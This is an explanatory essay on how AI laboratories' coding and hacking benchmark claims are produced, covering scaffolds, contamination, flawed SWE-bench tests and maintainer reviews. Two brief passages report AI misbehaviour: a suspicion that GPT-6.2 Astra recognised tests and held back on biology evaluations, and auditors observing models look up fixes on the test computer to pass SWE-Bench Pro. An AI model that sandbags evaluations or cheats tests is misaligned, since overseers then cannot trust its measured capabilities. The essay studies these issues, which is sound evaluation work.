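# How far to trust AI laboratories' claims about autonomous hacking and coding

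## What laboratories announce and how a headline number is made

AI laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, that train large AI models. When a laboratory releases a new model, it usually publishes a launch post and a system card. The launch post is written for the public and includes charts of test scores. The system card is longer and describes the laboratory's own tests of the model, including tests for dangerous abilities. Customers, security teams and governments read both, particularly for evidence of how well the model can write software and break into it.

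A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold (many testers say "harness"), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a scaffold, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A coding agent edits files and runs programs. A hacking agent looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what it should not, and then builds an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

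Laboratories call hacking or coding autonomous when an agent does it with little human help, but the amount of help varies. In one set of hacking tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the testers told the agent what kinds of vulnerability the target contained. When the agent failed a step, they gave it the answer and let it go on to the next.

### Six kinds of announcement

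Benchmark scores are the most common kind of claim. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, draws on real programming problems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted the company's self-reported score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known vulnerabilities. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

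A showcase project is a single piece of work that a laboratory puts on display. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists several from the Astra launch, including circuit-board layouts and web applications that the model built and put online straight from a prompt. A showcase establishes that the model managed the task at least once. Unlike the laboratory, the audience usually does not know how often the model failed first or how much a person helped.

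Counts of vulnerabilities, such as those in Anthropic's announcement of its model Claude Mythos Preview, are easier to check because the software's maintainers can confirm or reject each finding. But a count alone doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious or how many false alarms the laboratory's staff discarded before publishing.

Laboratories also report attacks in which criminals or state-backed hackers used a model against real targets. Outsiders can rarely establish how much of the attack the model carried out, because the laboratory holds the account logs. They have much the same problem checking statements about a laboratory's own productivity. Some of these statements are casual. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, says that many employees use Sol as their default model. Others are measured claims about faster research, like those the independent evaluator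 METR has reviewed at Anthropic.

The remaining kind is the statement that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the laboratory's own policy requires stronger safeguards. This is a decision more than a measurement. OpenAI's policy puts its "Critical" threshold for hacking at a model that meets either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended real systems without human intervention;
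- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Some weeks later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the threshold met. The published evidence included a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer once its browser opened an HTML file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. Whether such results amount to "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI both wrote the rule and applied it.

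Amazon's threshold differs from OpenAI's, so "below the threshold" means something different at each company. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model would let a non-expert discover and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what existing public tools allow, and concluded that it would not.

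### From the model to the headline

Every test score comes out of a series of choices, and most of them happen out of public view.

The laboratory first chooses which version of the model to test. Training produces many saved versions, called checkpoints, and versions under one name can differ in ability and in which requests they refuse. OpenAI's exploit scores for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI noted is not the default configuration. Testing with that access is sensible for measuring danger, but the scores are a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber will get. A buyer cannot verify which checkpoint produced a published score or whether the same one is on sale.

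The score also depends on the scaffold and on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and budget to get the best performance from a model. Meta's team tried a range of standing instructions for each area of ability and reported the highest result. For the hacking tasks, however, it gave the agent only a Bash shell and a Python shell, and it warned that richer tools might reveal abilities its tests had missed. Meta published this set-up in some detail, but when a laboratory keeps its scaffold private, outsiders cannot tell how much of the score is due to the scaffold.

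The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, which also limits the attempt's cost. Meta allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output and 15 minutes per attempt, after observing that successful runs usually ended well before the limit. Budgets matter even more in comparisons between companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, it said the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum.

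That choice can change a ranking as well as a price, and readers can compare only the settings plotted on a chart. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable led at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals at xhigh.

A high score may reflect contamination, the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI worried about this after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed serious vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. This makes the original result more believable, though the new test is internal and nobody outside can rerun it. Task lists can also differ within a single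 comparison. Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

A grader is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a set of hidden tests or a human reviewer. The same runs can produce very different but correct scores, depending on the rule the grader applies. Meta's agent took over none of ten practice machines, a score of 0%, but it completed 41% of the intermediate steps on average, with the help described above. Without the full record of the runs, an outsider has to trust that the grader counted the right things.

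The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model solves each task with probability *p* on every independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does, "within four attempts". Under this assumption, a model with a 70% chance on a single try would reach that figure. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial-analysis test correctly on all five attempts, which under the same assumption would correspond to about 91% on a single try.

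Neither conversion is exact, because real tasks differ in difficulty, but a system with a lower headline score can still perform more consistently. Both scoring rules have legitimate uses. Meta counted a hacking task as solved if any of ten attempts worked, reasoning that real attackers can try repeatedly. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about whether it succeeds every time.

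Finally, laboratories choose which results to publish. For several benchmarks, Krishna and colleagues reported the best result from Nova's three reasoning modes. That is cautious in a safety assessment, but the same choice would flatter the model in an advertisement. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 were somewhat selective and that some included only OpenAI's own models.

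The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a more serious version of this complaint about Astra's solutions to open mathematical problems. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, he objected that OpenAI had not reported which problems the model tried and failed to solve, leaving "a numerator without a denominator". He raised it because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using Fable, a model already on public sale. Alpöge works for a competitor, and his replication does not make Astra's solutions any less real. But the episode suggests that Astra's apparent lead was partly due to the choice of problems.

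### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much one of these choices, the scaffold, can change a score, although it tests neither hacking nor coding. Its owner, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, ran the same models in two scaffolds and published both results.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

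ARC Prize's "standard" harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the two later models, from ARC Prize's figures as quoted by Mowshowitz.

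| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, $26,100 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 |

GPT-6.2 Astra thus became the first model to score 100%, but it scored 70.3% when it had to rely on its own notes. The adapted scaffold also cost about one-sixth as much.

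OpenAI had argued for such a set-up before Astra came out. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that a generic scaffold underrates models whose commercial users run them with better memory. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fair only if every company's model gets the same treatment.

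The foundation had reason to be wary of custom scaffolds. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-written scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Most of the ingenuity behind the high score came from the people who wrote the scaffold. This objection applies much less to the OpenAI adapter, which supplies general memory features but no strategy for any particular game.

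The 100% therefore fairly measures what OpenAI's model can do with the memory that OpenAI provides, while the 70.3% is the figure to compare with other companies' results in the standard scaffold. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% wrongly credits the new model with the effect of a new scaffold. In the official scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase.

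ARC Prize's fuller results for GPT-6 Astra also show some of the other choices behind the headline number. The foundation tried six reasoning settings in each scaffold. The 99.9% came from the setting called "high", while the maximum setting got 98.6%. In the standard scaffold, the model did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%). This odd result may be partly due to chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more, between about $17,000 and $50,000. Outsiders can check these details because ARC Prize publishes its costs, its testing software and replays of the games. However, ARC Prize itself cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

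### Reasons to claim more and reasons to claim less

A high score helps a laboratory sell its model and raise money. Marcus wrote that OpenAI was under heavy economic and competitive pressure and needed a win. In *GPT-6 Astra: Too Good*, the newsletter writer Alberto judged that the Astra launch had seriously hurt Anthropic's pitch to investors ahead of its stock-market listing. Large claims also attract attention. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, whose test supplied the most striking number, said it was not claiming that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

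Capability thresholds, by contrast, give laboratories a reason to prefer low results, because crossing one can delay and restrict a model's release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group, and warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Meta found its model no more capable at hacking than other freely available models and, on that basis, released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

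How far to trust a result like Meta's depends on how hard the testers tried. Meta's testers did not retrain the model to remove its safety training, although anyone who downloads the weights can do so. They acknowledged the omission and said they planned to include such retraining in future tests. Regulation and liability probably give laboratories a further reason to claim low capability. If a laboratory says its model can break into well-defended systems, a regulator or a court could later use that statement as evidence that the laboratory knew of the danger.

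A single announcement can serve more than one of these incentives. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it to security firms as the strongest tool on the market. A number can also be too low without anyone at the laboratory intending it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, suspected that it had held back on some of the biology tests.

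In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

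Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still much too low. Todd expected models to reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year earlier. The forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, but the score was already 94% in September.

This is good evidence against dismissing laboratories' claims as hype. It is weaker evidence that any particular launch figure is sound, because Todd scored predictions about the future, many of them against benchmarks, whose results can be affected by all the choices described above. Revenue is a more independent measure, and it also counts against dismissing the claims. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters,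 Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

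## How coding benchmarks are scored and where they fail

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for most later coding benchmarks. It takes its problems from the public history of open-source software. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer then proposes a change to the code, usually with tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. Once the maintainers accept the change, the project's history contains a problem, a solution and a way to check the solution. SWE-bench collected 2,294 of these sets from twelve Python projects (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026).

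Each one becomes a task in the following way:

1. The benchmark's makers restore the code as it stood before the fix.
2. They give the agent this code and the text of the issue. They withhold the tests and the human-written fix, which serves as the reference solution.
3. The agent edits the code and submits its changes, known as a patch.
4. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. The patch must turn all of them from fail to pass.
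5. The grader also runs regression tests, which already passed on the old code. They must keep passing, so a patch gets no credit if it solves one problem by creating another.

If a single test in either group fails, the whole task counts as failed.

Scoring a patch by whether it passes the project's tests is easy, but developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, not to judge every fix someone might write after reading the issue. Tests that are too strict reject correct patches and make the score too low, while tests that are too loose accept incomplete patches and make it too high. The issue can also leave out something the tests require.

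OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench in 2024, after the company found that the benchmark's tests were often too specific. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. SWE-bench Verified then became the standard coding benchmark in model launches.

In September 2025, Scale AI, which provides evaluation services to AI laboratories, released a harder successor. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) aims for the complex problems that programmers face in large companies. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and another part uses private code from startups. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* explains that human experts rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements, so the agent gets more information than a typical issue contains. Even so, the best models scored only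 about 23% at launch, according to Scale Labs, compared with over 70% on Verified.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features that the task description did not specify in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

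One of the overly strict tasks, pylint-4551, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this happened to name a new function `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name. A patch that does everything the user asked but names the function something else will fail, because the import crashes the test file before it checks anything.

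The task sympy-18199 has the other flaw. A developer of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with one function in a single change. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one, a case where the function misses zero as a solution. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models read the description and tests of every task in both benchmarks and judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. They counted a task as too strict only if both models agreed, and flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public part of Pro. On tasks that people had already assessed,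 the method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, although they could measure the second rate only on Verified.

The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks might also be harder, so this gap alone doesn't show that the failed patches were correct. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged requirements, then reran 2,186 failed patches from those submissions, and 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so part of the 61% must come from weaker tests accepting incorrect patches. Counting the full 61% as correct would raise each submission's score by 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu present as an upper bound.

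### Answers the models have already seen

Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% on Verified for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to a table in R&D World (2026). If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. If the reported score covers all 500 tasks, Mythos 5 passed at least 59 of the 82. Loose tests cannot explain most of these passes, since nearly all the flaws were tests that required too much. The model may have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the surrounding code or memorized them in training.

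OpenAI found that its own model, GPT-5.2, drew on memory when solving a benchmark task. The task, django-14725, was one of 31 the model solved that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a tool for building websites, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

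The company then tested for contamination across Verified. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 knew the description, the reference fix and the tests. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions. People reviewed the strongest examples before OpenAI published them:

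- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence from a Django issue about missing usernames. It reproduced the exact fix, including a condition about missing passwords that the hint had not mentioned.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, had changed. It quoted the affected code and the comment above it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

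The training data for these models clearly included some of the answers. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so its probe does not show how much contamination raised any model's score.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece while human experts watched for details the model had not been given. Every model they tested showed clear leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests. The team then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

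Chen and colleagues tested whether disguised code is simply harder to work with by applying the same disguise to tasks created after the models' release. The models took more steps but succeeded about as often, which makes memory the better explanation for the losses on Verified. The team tested smaller or older models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

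A simpler method is to compare a model's code with the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also appear in the public original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. Contamination can therefore favour one company's models over another's. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made a similar comparison on refactoring and test-writing tasks and found no sign of word-for-word copying. This method detects only copied text, so it misses cases where a model remembers which function to change but writes the change in its own way.

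*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. A memorised answer should be the same each time, while solutions the model works out should vary. The method needs no access to the training data, but it probably works poorly when a problem has one obvious short fix. Laboratories also run their own checks. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic's release notes for Opus 4.7 describe screening its benchmark results for signs of memorisation and leaving suspect problems out of its headline numbers.

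### What OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores on February 23, 2026, it recommended Pro instead. Its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Pro had more serious problems than Verified. The post reports an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, in which the most common flaw was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because the original developers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of", and the benchmark's makers had copied the tests from before anyone corrected the mistake.

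OpenAI came to a similar view in its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on July 8, 2026 (date from Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. A researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark) after AI agents had investigated each task several times. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it.

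OpenAI's audit again found overly strict tests and underspecified instructions, along with misleading instructions and tests that were too loose. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The audit reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks in detail, so it could have missed flaws in the other 445.

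OpenAI did not say how many of the model's passes were on broken tasks, but its figures imply a minimum. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound. Even if the model passed all of those, its other 105 passes were on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

A model can pass some broken tasks without having memorised the answers, because loose tests can accept an incomplete fix. OpenAI's engineers judged loose tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agent-led review put the figure at 4.1%, or about 30. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other flaw by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents'. The score alone does not show how it passed those. It might have chosen the same details as the original developer, followed conventions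 elsewhere in the code or remembered the fix. It might also have found the fix on the test computer, a form of cheating that several auditors observed on Pro.

### Tests that accept incomplete fixes

The startup Datacurve had already audited Pro in May 2026, while launching a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve picked 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's graders had accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of cases and rejected a correct one in 24%. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

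VentureBeat puts the total at about a third of all verdicts, so the two percentages seem to be shares of all attempts. In that case, Pro's graders made the models look about 15 points worse than they were. Datacurve has an interest in showing that a rival's benchmark is faulty, and no human checked the AI judge's individual verdicts. But Datacurve published its tasks, software and full run records, so outsiders can check the work.

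*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at patches that had passed and reached nearly the opposite result. For each patch, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for those the patch might violate. A new test counted only if the reference fix passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent then checked that the task description required the behaviour being tested. The table shows the share of passing patches that failed such a test and the effect on the overall score. The Verified and Pro scores are for GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, while the DeepSWE score combines published runs from several models.

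| Benchmark | Passing patches refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

Datacurve's figures imply that the score on Pro is about 15 points too low, while Yao and colleagues found a score 15 points too high. Yao and colleagues could only lower scores, because they never looked at rejected patches. The results for DeepSWE are harder to reconcile. Datacurve found almost no wrong patches among those its graders accepted, while Yao and colleagues refuted more than two in five. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), another AI-based audit, rated the quality of the tests and kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of Pro's 731.

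The likely reason is that the audits used different standards for a correct patch. Datacurve's judge checked whether a patch solved the problem. Yao and colleagues searched for any case in which it broke a stated or implied requirement. In one of their examples, the task was to add a way to assign values to selected positions in a list, including in reverse order. The patch worked on ordinary lists but failed when a program assigned a list to its own reversed positions. This is a real bug, but the same search would probably find similar bugs in plenty of code that competent people write.

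It can also be unclear whether the patch or the task description is at fault. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper method that reuses tests from one patch on other patches for the same task. Only about half of the patches that this method refuted also failed the full audit, and they attribute this mainly to underspecified instructions. Their corrected scores are therefore best read as the share of patches in which a determined search found no faults. The other patches may still be useful, and the scores do not measure whether maintainers would accept a patch.

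### Repairs and replacements

Scale AI responded to the criticism of Pro by rebuilding the benchmark with the company Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

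The 480 altered tasks far outnumber those OpenAI counted as broken, partly because they include 228 that mostly needed changes to the grading software. Another 141 had tests that required something the instructions never mentioned. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions did not say that "Sample.app" should appear as "Sample", and no model had passed. Once the instructions stated the rule, all five systems that the team compared solved it.

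On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%. This is good evidence that flawed tasks had been lowering the best models' scores, but the new scores may be too high. The engineers wrote almost no new tests. They discarded 33 tasks for inadequate tests and strengthened the tests for one, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found about 69 tasks with that problem, and Yao and colleagues had shown that 29.2% of passing patches on the original version were wrong. The repaired tasks also come from public code that is older than the models. Dan and colleagues blocked agents from looking up the fix during the test, but they acknowledge that this doesn't stop models from using answers memorised in training.

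Laboratories had meanwhile begun to report other benchmarks. In June 2026 Anthropic was still publishing scores on both Verified and Pro. By September OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE 1.1 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to InfoQ (2026). Terminal-Bench gives agents a command line and a range of practical tasks, some of them in software engineering. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites a score of 43.5% for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and a tie for first place on the Coding Agent Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis. The index had replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June.

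DeepSWE removes one source of contamination. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the original projects, so the public code that models trained on did not contain the answers. Datacurve has since published the tasks, and later models may train on them. DeepSWE's hand-written graders check what the program does rather than how the code looks. The current versions of Terminal-Bench have had less outside scrutiny. The LessWrong post on Pro mentions an earlier audit of version 2, but laboratories now cite versions 3.0 and 4.0.

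Some newer benchmarks keep most of their tasks secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 tasks, which experts wrote for codebases they knew well, and 76 of them are secret. Secrecy protects against contamination, but it also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the flaws in Verified and Pro.

### Which comparisons survive

The rise in scores on Pro is too large for the broken tasks to explain. Even in the worst case, where the early 23.3% came entirely from sound tasks and the later model passed all 249 broken ones, the score on sound tasks would have doubled from 35% to 70%. This calculation doesn't rule out memorised or copied answers on the sound tasks, but Opus 5 achieved a near-perfect score with lookups blocked, so copying is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

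Small gaps between models are much less reliable. If every patch that Aggarwal and Hu rescued counted as a success, 28 of the 30 leading submissions to Verified would change rank, some by as many as ten places. They also cite an earlier project, SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed and changed the rank of all 30 submissions. Flawed tasks do not affect every model equally, so the errors may not cancel out.

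Replacing one benchmark with another can also change scores and rankings. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. In Datacurve's own results, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

Scores from different testers are even riskier to compare. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, while OpenAI's launch figure for GPT-5.5 was 58.6%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tries to avoid this problem in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by running every model in the same set-up. This removes differences in scaffold and settings, but not in what each model has memorised.

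Large gaps between models on the same tasks are more reliable than small ones. On the 51 hardest tasks in the repaired Pro, Opus 5 solved 98.0% and Haiku 5.5 solved 52.9%, and no audit suggests errors large enough to reverse that order. But the 0.3-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the full set is about two tasks out of 642, well within the margin of error that Dan and colleagues report.

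## Whether coding scores carry over to real software work

In a real software project, new code has to do more than pass tests. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the main code. Maintainers want code that works, is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break the rest of the software.

In March 2026 the nonprofit METR measured how many benchmark passes would get through this kind of review, in a study called *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* ("PR" means pull request).

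### What maintainers would accept

METR recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

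The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they handle real pull requests, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The set included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so even code that was once good enough to merge often fails a second review. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

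METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, which means it does half as well as the original developers did under the same review. The benchmark score doesn't need this adjustment because the human patches pass all the tests.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the inconsistency of human reviewers.

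Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the reported problem. The proportions varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. A benchmark that records only passes and failures does not show these differences.

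The comparison is unfair to the models because each had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

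METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, which looks doubtful because other auditors have found many overly strict tests in Verified. But when the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix, and correcting for this hardly changed the result.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later models score much higher on Verified and may write better code, so subtracting 24 points from a score published in late 2026 would be a mistake. METR also found signs that acceptance by maintainers was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This evidence is weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. The study does establish that a score of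 60% on Verified does not mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help.

### Whether developers get more done

Maintainer reviews show how good the code is that an agent writes without help. Most programmers work alongside the agent and correct it as they go, and employers want to know how much more programmers produce this way.

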